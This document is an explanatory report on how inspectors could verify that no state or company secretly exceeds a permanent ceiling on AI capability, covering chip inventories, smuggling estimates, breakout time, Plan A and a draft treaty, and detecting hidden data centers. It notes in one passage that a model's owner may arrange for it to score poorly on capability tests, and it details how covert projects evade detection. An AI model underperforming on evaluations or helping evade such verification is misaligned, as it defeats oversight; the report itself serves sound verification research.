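# Verifying that no actor secretly exceeds a permanent ceiling on AI capability

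## What has to be verified

A permanent ceiling on AI capability is an agreed upper limit, with no expiry date, on what any AI system may be able to do. It would bar every government, company and group from building or running a system above the limit. A verifier would have to check compliance. This could be an international inspectorate or the intelligence service of a suspicious rival. Its main concern would be a covert project, an organized and concealed effort to exceed the ceiling while everyone else stays below it.

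Most of the interest in such limits comes from people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task. They think that it might escape human control, or that it would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Verification is so important because of the fear of a rival's advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them behind.

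Governments have so far agreed on much less than a ceiling on AI capability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts saying that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Neither step limits what anyone may build.

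The verifier of a ceiling must show that nobody has exceeded it. Finding one forbidden model on one computer would prove a violation, but proving that there are none would require searching every place such a model could be, and repeating the search regularly. No inspectorate can do that. It can work out what a violation would require, look for those things where they ought to be visible, and estimate how likely it is that the search would have missed a real violation. Confidence in a clean result depends on how thorough the search was. The verifier can also shift some of the burden of proof onto the states it inspects. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

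### Chips, training and FLOP

Frontier models currently need thousands of AI chips, which makes secret development far easier to detect than if it could be done on a laptop. These chips are processors built for the repetitive arithmetic that the models consist of. To add up different chips, analysts commonly convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, or H100-equivalents. Few factories can make such chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Operators wire the chips together into clusters in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

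A developer uses a cluster for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Inference runs the finished model. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that lower speed, a thousand H100s need about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP.

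If a ceiling forbids both training and running models above it, verifiers have to check for both. Training at the frontier is large, slow and expensive, so it leaves traces. It produces a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. A verifier that watches only for large training runs would miss an actor who had stolen a forbidden model or secretly kept one from before the agreement.

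The ceiling limits capability, while a chip count or an electricity bill is evidence about computing. Baker and colleagues write that even if a verifier could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, it would take a separate analysis to show that the rule addresses the danger. A verifier could therefore measure the computing correctly and still be wrong about whether a model exceeds the ceiling.

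### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals. Their study is a RAND working paper which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review when it appeared, but the breakdown is a clear one and does not depend on any particular technology. The verifier has to establish that:

1. declared computing did what its owner said it did, so that the trained models and their outputs came about as claimed;
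2. the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for instance a score below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities;
3. the owners of known data centers have accounted for all the use of those centers;
4. nobody has a hidden AI data center, or a large scattered collection of AI chips, that could serve for a violation.

"Declared" here means reported by the owner. The report need not reveal trade secrets if the technology for checking it can keep them confidential. Baker and colleagues consider a state determined to conceal what it is doing, which is the right adversary for a ceiling. But their scope is narrower than a ceiling's, because they deal with the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and deliberately leave out smaller activities. This excludes a stolen model running on a few dozen chips, as well as AI-enabled weapons in the field. On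 the latter, Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed regulation of mobile devices to meet severe political obstacles.

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar division. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, requires a state's declaration to be correct, meaning the listed material and facilities are as described, and complete, meaning nothing has been left off the list. For decades its inspectors worked mainly on correctness. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program, some of it at the research center they visited. Their regular checks on Iraq's declared material had revealed almost nothing about it. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors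 more information and wider access. In its annual findings, the agency can normally conclude only that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use if a state doesn't have the protocol in force. It extends this conclusion to *all* nuclear material in the country only where the protocol is in force, and after a good deal of further evaluation.

In these terms, checking what declared chips did is a question of correctness. Hidden data centers and unreported work in known ones are both failures of completeness, and Iraq did the nuclear equivalent of both. Completeness is much harder to check, because an inspector checking the correctness of a declaration at least knows which building to visit. A model's properties have no good nuclear counterpart. Plutonium behaves the same way whoever owns it, and an instrument can identify it, but a model's abilities can be found only by testing, and the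 owner may have arranged for it to do badly on the tests.

### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA works toward a detection goal made up of three numbers: how large a violation its inspectors must catch, how soon, and with what probability. Like every other inspectorate, it does not promise to catch every violation.

The size is called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have commonly aimed for a 90 percent probability of detection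 for the most sensitive material. All of these figures involve judgment. Critics have argued for decades that the 8-kilogram figure is too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Verifying a ceiling on AI requires the same three numbers. The counterpart of a significant quantity would be the amount of computing, measured as a number of H100-equivalents running for a number of months, at which the verifier could no longer rule out a model above the ceiling. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so the verifier would have to keep lowering this number.

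The probability of detection also means little unless it refers to a stated period. If a verifier has a 50 percent chance of catching a covert project in any one year, it would miss one project in eight over three years, provided that each year's chance is independent of the others. The chances may not be independent, because a hiding place that fooled the inspectors in the first year will probably fool them in the second unless they change how they search.

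### Detection time and breakout time

Detection is useless if it comes too late for anyone to act on it. Breakout time is the time a covert project needs to get from its start to a capability above the ceiling. Detection time runs from the same start to the moment when the verifier has convincing evidence. Between the evidence and the end of the project lies the response, which may include a demand for inspection, sanctions or something rougher. The condition that an agreement has to meet is

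detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that crossing the ceiling takes a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a covert project has 20,000 H100-equivalents in a disused factory. At the working speed given earlier, the run takes two years. Fitting out the factory takes another six months, so breakout time is 30 months. The verifier has a 90 percent chance of finding convincing evidence by month 18, and the other parties then need 8 months to demand access, argue about the answer and shut the site down. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that they shut it down by month 26, at least 4 months before breakout. If the project had 40,000 chips instead, the run would take one year and breakout time would fall to 18 months. With detection at month 18, the shutdown would then come 8 months too late.

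A project of twice the size is also easier to notice, so detection time should fall as well. The cheater can choose a large, fast project that many people may spot or a small, slow one that perhaps nobody will, so the verifier has to be able to detect a project of any size before it breaks out. Small projects are a greater problem under a permanent ceiling, because a project that needs thirty years to break out is then a violation in progress, whereas it would be harmless under a ten-year agreement.

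Breakout time depends as much on where the cheater starts as on how many chips it has. A company that has lawfully trained a model just below the ceiling may already have done most of the work needed to exceed it. An actor that kept a forbidden model from before the agreement has a breakout time close to zero, because it only needs enough chips to run the model. Faster inspections wouldn't help in that case, so the parties would have to deal with it when the agreement begins.

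### Two proposals that would need it

Nobody has published a detailed plan for a permanent ceiling, but two recent proposals would need much the same verification for years or decades. One is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo released in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation and states that it is not the group's best guess about the future. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

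*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two countries would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. Both would move their chips into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side could audit. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and the chips would eventually carry software that either country could use to stop them from running. Frontier training centers would also publish their methods. Data centers that serve customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. That exemption is commercially reasonable,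 but the verifier would still have to make sure that nobody secretly trains a model in those data centers.

According to Alexander, Plan A expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be located, and estimates a breakout time of somewhat more than a decade for a covert project using the rest to reach a decisive advantage. The deal runs for about eleven years, so the margin is thin, and the estimate rests on the planners' own model. Alexander cites the covert project as one reason not to prolong the deal.

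Several critics called the plan's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. The comparison works well for registered factories and buyers but less well for finding unregistered chips, where intrusive searches would be hardest to avoid. Semafor's *View* likens the plan's politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set self-interest aside.

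The other proposal is a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the advance toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft has no schedule for raising the limit, so it is closer to a permanent ceiling than Plan A is. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The limits are deliberately strict because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it, although people could keep using existing AI.

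To make the limits checkable, the draft bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the working speed used above, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the ban substantially hinders forbidden runs. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so the owner of a legal cluster could carry out a run that requires approval without asking for it. (Using 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs about twice as fast, would roughly halve both times.)

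Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers research as well as chips, because better algorithms would let developers get more out of a permitted run. It restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. Counting chips reveals little about what researchers are working out on paper, so the draft uses interviews and whistleblowers to verify this part of the agreement.

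## Accounting for the world's AI chips

A covert project needs AI chips, and almost all of them come from a few companies that keep records of what they make. The verifier can therefore begin with an inventory: work out how many chips exist, and then try to say where each one is. The basic sum is

chips made − chips located − chips verifiably retired = chips unaccounted for.

If the first three numbers are right, the remainder is the most that a covert project could have outside monitored sites. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object with a serial number. Plutonium passes through a processing plant as a liquid in pipes and tanks, so inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement is slightly off. A count of chips could in principle be exact,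 and the errors come from missing or false records.

### The sum with current figures

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) roughly estimates that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced. They use that figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a judgment, and they give no calculation for it.

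The "chips" in the paper are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The paper's figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, which is consistent with the paper's figures of 1.12 million out of 20.2 million, or 5.5 percent.

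The difference between H100-equivalents and physical chips matters to anyone who has to find the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules on China, counts as only 0.15. A missing million H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 B200s or nearly 7 million H20s. The unit also measures capacity for training better than capacity for inference, which means running finished models. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. An inventory should record the number of chips of each model and convert them to H100-equivalents only afterwards.

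A larger problem with counting 15.7 million chips as "located" is that only their owners are known, and a company may own chips in dozens of buildings or rent space in someone else's. Epoch's public catalog of large data centers covers about 15 percent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. If the equation counts only chips at known sites, about 17 million are still unlocated in public research. An inspectorate would locate far more, because owners would have to give it addresses, and Epoch looked only for facilities big enough to confirm from public sources. But the remainder of a million is right only if every traced owner really has its chips and will show them.

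### How much error the verifier can afford

A 1 percent error in counting this stock amounts to about 200,000 chips. The covert project in the earlier example had a tenth as many, 20,000, and needed 30 months to break out.

Errors in the separate terms also add up. Suppose that the verifier knows both the number made and the number located with a standard error of 1 percent, and takes 15.7 million as the number located. The two errors are then 202,000 and 157,000. If they are independent, the error in the remainder is

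√(202,000² + 157,000²) ≈ 256,000.

Even honest record-keeping would leave some chips unexplained, so the verifier can't treat every unexplained chip as evidence of cheating. If it tolerates a false alarm one time in twenty, and the errors follow a bell curve, it has to set its alarm about 420,000 chips above the unexplained number it would expect from honest parties. A diversion of about 750,000 chips would then set off the alarm nine times in ten, but a diversion of 100,000 would do so only about one time in ten. To detect a diversion of 20,000 chips nine times in ten, the verifier would have to cut its combined error to about 7,000 chips, or one chip in 3,000.

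Public estimates are far less precise than that. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Google designs for itself amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the entire remainder of a million. The uncertainty is large because the total is pieced together from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' books could reduce it a great deal.

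They would also have to check that the list of manufacturers is complete. Epoch's total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made about 700,000 of these. The other 200,000 or so come from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, and appear to be missing from the world total. That omission alone would be 1 percent of the stock, though ChinaTalk adds that the Chinese chips may not perform as well as their makers claim, so the true figures may be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

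### Following a new chip

The verifier can get much closer to one chip in 3,000 with chips made after the agreement starts, because it can follow each one from the factory.

A factory prints many processors at once on a disc of silicon, then cuts them apart and tests them. A packaging plant joins each good processor to stacks of very fast memory, and a server maker installs the finished chip. Only a few companies can do some of these steps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and packaging, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

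Inspectors can count components and chips at each stage of production and compare the totals. Suppose a chip takes five memory stacks, the memory makers have delivered 5 million stacks, and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 4.5 million stacks. The plant must explain the other 500,000, which may be spoiled or in storage, or may have gone into 100,000 chips that it did not report. To hide those chips, a cheater would have to falsify the records of at least two companies consistently, which may be in different countries.

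Some processors always fail their tests, so a government that wanted to hide chips could have a factory report good ones as failures. Inspectors would also need to watch the rejects being destroyed and compare the failure rate with that of similar factories. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, and found that seven include a registry of chip locations but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without factory inspections, a registry relies on manufacturers to report honestly how many chips they made, which is a particular weakness when a manufacturer answers to the government under suspicion. Plan A avoids this weakness by putting auditors in the factories, which Astral Codex Ten says include those of China's SMIC as well as TSMC and Intel.

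A manufacturer could also tamper with the chips themselves, for instance to make them report a false identity. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine tampering from design through manufacture. They conclude that no single technique protects against it well enough and recommend several layers of defense.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could not make frontier chips in a secret factory today, because frontier chip factories are too large and complex. Secret factories will become more feasible if a violation comes to need fewer or simpler chips, but they expect that a factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied. If inspectors couldn't track production at a known factory, the parties could halt production there.

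Once a chip leaves the packaging plant, the registry would hold its serial number, model, owner and address. Seller and buyer would both report each sale, and customs officers would report each border crossing, so that a false report by one party would conflict with the others' reports. Transport is a weak point. Chips that can report their own location reveal little while they are in a crate or a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they suspected were bound for China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Trackers work for a few suspicious crates, but for routine shipments the verifier could seal the crates at the factory and check the seals on arrival.

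Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them, which they can do by checking a fairly small random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, checking 230 entries gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because 0.99^230 is about 0.1. If only 20,000 are missing out of 20.2 million, the sample has to be about 2,300 for the same chance. Inspectors would also have to freeze all chip movements during a count or visit several sites at once, so that the owner can't move chips to the next site ahead of them. Sampling can't find chips that never entered the registry, which only the production count can reveal.

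The last entry is retirement, where probably the simplest fraud in the system is to report a working chip as broken. To guard against this, owners would have to keep failed chips until an inspector had matched the serial numbers and watched a machine shred them, memory included. Good figures on how long AI chips last would also help the verifier identify owners whose chips seemed to fail unusually early. Neither ChinaTalk's estimate for China nor Koopmanschap and Barten's sum accounts for burned-out chips. If owners scrapped 5 percent of the stock each year, an assumption for illustration, that would be about a million H100-equivalents a year. A verifier that accepted paperwork as proof of scrapping could lose track of as many chips in one year as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be missing now.

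### Chips made before the agreement

Nobody tracked the existing chips from the factory, so the verifier has to reconstruct their history from company records kept for other reasons. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch notes may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Vendors also hold unsold stock, which Epoch's totals leave out. Sales records usually identify a first buyer, but that buyer may have resold the chips, gone out of business or never been a real company.

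Chip smuggling into China shows how misleading such records can be. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Wire China describes a case in which, according to federal investigators, a Texas businessman used a Houston shell company to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, so on paper the chips had gone to an American customer. The court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part.

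In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates this at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

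Another suspected case closely illustrates the balance equation. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves roughly 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that they went to China. Finding the gap required both the import records and the count at the sites, because either one alone would have looked normal.

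Epoch counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents across all such allegations from 2024 and 2025. It then estimates the true total in two ways, by scaling up the known diversions to account for undetected ones and by multiplying the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each sells. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

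ChinaTalk reached a median of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk also raised its estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro indictment became public. An estimate that can change this much after one case is a poor basis for declaring that a state has nothing hidden.

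More recent work has traced only small numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. In September it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that 50 shipments worth $13.4 million had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At 2025 prices, $13.4 million would buy a few hundred H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Smugglers have strong reasons to keep chips out of documents, and the CNAS (2025) study that Epoch and ChinaTalk both used describes dealers who worked through overseas shell companies and labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

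Better checks on buyers would stop some of this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises sellers to check who owns a customer, whether its business fits the order, and whether it was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. A front company with an older registration and a plausible line of business might still pass.

The smuggling estimates don't transfer directly to a ceiling, because China's government has not promised to help enforce American export controls, and selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. Under an agreement, the government would have to declare those chips, and the parties could encourage this by letting owners register smuggled chips without penalty in the first months. That might close much of the gap. But it would not help if a government was itself hiding chips, and such a government could use its customs service and police to protect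 the smugglers.

Negotiations would give an actor that planned to cheat time to stockpile chips. Talks on a ceiling would be public or at least widely suspected, and chips bought during them would leave the same sales records as any others. The parties could reduce this risk by starting factory inspections and the registry before the rest of the agreement was ready. The world's stock of chips would also grow quickly during negotiations. Epoch's first published total was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, and its figures implied about 20 million only a few months later.

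Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the verifier controls all new production, it only has to find hidden chips once, when the agreement starts, because no more can reach secret sites. The hidden chips also wear out. At the 5 percent a year assumed above, a secret stock of one million would shrink to about 600,000 in ten years and 360,000 in twenty. Repairs may be difficult too, since ChinaTalk expects Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, though other engineers might manage it. But this decline is too slow to help much in preventing a breakout in the first few years.

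### Plan A's estimate of what could stay hidden

In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing when the deal starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval. It assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently.

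People discussing the plan have quoted several other figures, which seem to conflict only because they use different bases. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the total that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Figure | Share of world AI computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
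| Median estimate of what China could divert | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if 98.5% of chips are located | 1.5% | 3 million |

The median of 1.5 million is not adjusted for the chance that the United States later finds the project. Alexander gives the 98.5 percent figure without deriving it. It leaves slightly more chips unmonitored than the high end of the interval, so it is probably a rounded worst case, and Plan A's central expectation is that more than 99 percent of chips would be monitored. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's statement in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99 percent of the relevant computing is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

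Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder is a much larger share of the stock than Plan A's, at 5 percent (a million out of 20.2 million). But they start from what outsiders can learn from public sources, while Plan A assumes that two governments have the manufacturers' records and a deal that gives them access. The same million would be only 0.5 percent of the stock in 2029, well inside Plan A's interval.

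A small hidden share of chips is less reassuring under a permanent ceiling than under Plan A. The share matters in Plan A because a covert project there is racing lawful projects that keep advancing, and with a small share it falls behind. Under a permanent ceiling, lawful projects stop advancing, so how soon a covert project exceeds the ceiling depends on the number of hidden chips, however many monitored chips there are. At the working speed used earlier, even the 200,000 H100-equivalents at the low end of the interval could complete the example's forbidden training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than three months.

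## Searching for hidden data centers

A verifier that has lost track of some chips can look for the building where they are being used. To train a model with them, someone has to install them somewhere, wire them together, power them and cool them, and this leaves traces that don't depend on the chips' paperwork.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, such as satellite photography, from those that need its approval. A government hiding a data center will not willingly supply accurate electricity records, so other states have to rely mostly on satellites and other remote sensors to find it.

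### Power and heat

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At the same rate, 10,000 draw about 13 MW and 1,000 draw about 1.3 MW. The figure depends on what is counted. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 MW per 1,000 chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 chips because they include the rest of the servers and the network.

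Many industrial sites draw this much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. The covert project in the earlier example, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, would draw about 26 MW, roughly a third of the average mine's capacity.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to that. At an older Google site in Nebraska, the figure is now about 1.2 kilowatts, but the projections in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply that it will fall to 0.44 by late 2028 as Google adds newer chips.

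Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the newest chips could match 100,000 H100s on about 12 MW. But a covert project would benefit only if it could get the newer chips. If inspectors control production, the hidden chips will need as much power in ten years as they do now.

The most direct evidence of electricity use is the utility's own records. An AI cluster draws a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses also run around the clock. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.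 Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. Getting utility records requires the host state's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them at all. Large generators are sometimes visible in satellite images, though, and Epoch AI has identified gas turbines at Abilene this way.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, which infrared cameras can detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stand out because it stays within a narrow temperature range all day. Heat can also show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* flying a thermal drone over a 50 MW data center building with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but all of them were cold, so the company concluded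 that the building was not yet running. Drones need access to the airspace, while infrared satellites need no permission but produce less detailed images. Other industrial buildings give off heat too, so a warm roof is only a reason to look more closely.

### Cooling equipment and construction

Cooling equipment is often better evidence of a data center than heat is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. Many buildings have one of these features, but few have all three.

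A cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, so the size of its cooling plant is suspicious in itself. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is still well over 100,000. A single cooling tower on a small building is therefore weak evidence, and analysts would have to look for an unusually large array.

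Construction is visible from above for months. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 can show cleared land and new roofs, and commercial images can then show the fans on a cooling unit. If an informant names a building in the eighth year of an agreement, analysts can use archived images to see when its cooling units arrived.

Hidden data centers are hard to find because so many people are building data centers legally. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts 831 construction sites and more than 23,000 MW of capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. A covert site of 130 MW would be about half a percent of that capacity. A ceiling that required owners to register new data centers would make the search much easier, since analysts could remove the registered ones from their list of sites to check.

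Building permits can help identify the rest. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may contain the site's address, owner and blueprints. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* shows how much an outsider can find even when companies are secretive, as when Meta used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. But this method only works where local governments require permits and publish them. A state running a covert project could exempt itself from the requirement or classify the application.

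### Purchases and network links

A data center needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches as well as chips. Baker and colleagues propose using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites. If the suppliers are abroad, their own governments can require them to cooperate, even if the host state objects.

Data centers need enough equipment that buying it leaves records. One standard design for 8,192 chips, cited by Teague and colleagues, uses 256 network switches connected to 36 larger ones. Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $38 billion per 1,000 MW of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the site. At that rate, a 130 MW project costs about $5 billion and a 1.3 MW project about $50 million. If the owner already has the servers, the new spending falls by about two thirds. Banks, cloud companies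 and cryptocurrency miners buy much of the same equipment, so investigators would look for orders without a plausible customer.

Network traffic is less useful for finding hidden data centers. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but almost all of it stays inside the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outside traffic is modest and intermittent, and at best a weak signal. Intelligence agencies can try to intercept it without the host's permission, but ordinary businesses move similar amounts of data, so volume alone would not distinguish a hidden data center from a business.

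### How small a site can the verifier find?

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of sites with Scher and Thiergart's power figure. The last column uses the working speed given earlier and the forbidden training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the example.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
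| 100,000 | 130 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Factories, university campuses, other data centers | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 400 years |

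Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive appearance.

The threshold of 10,000 is based on one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

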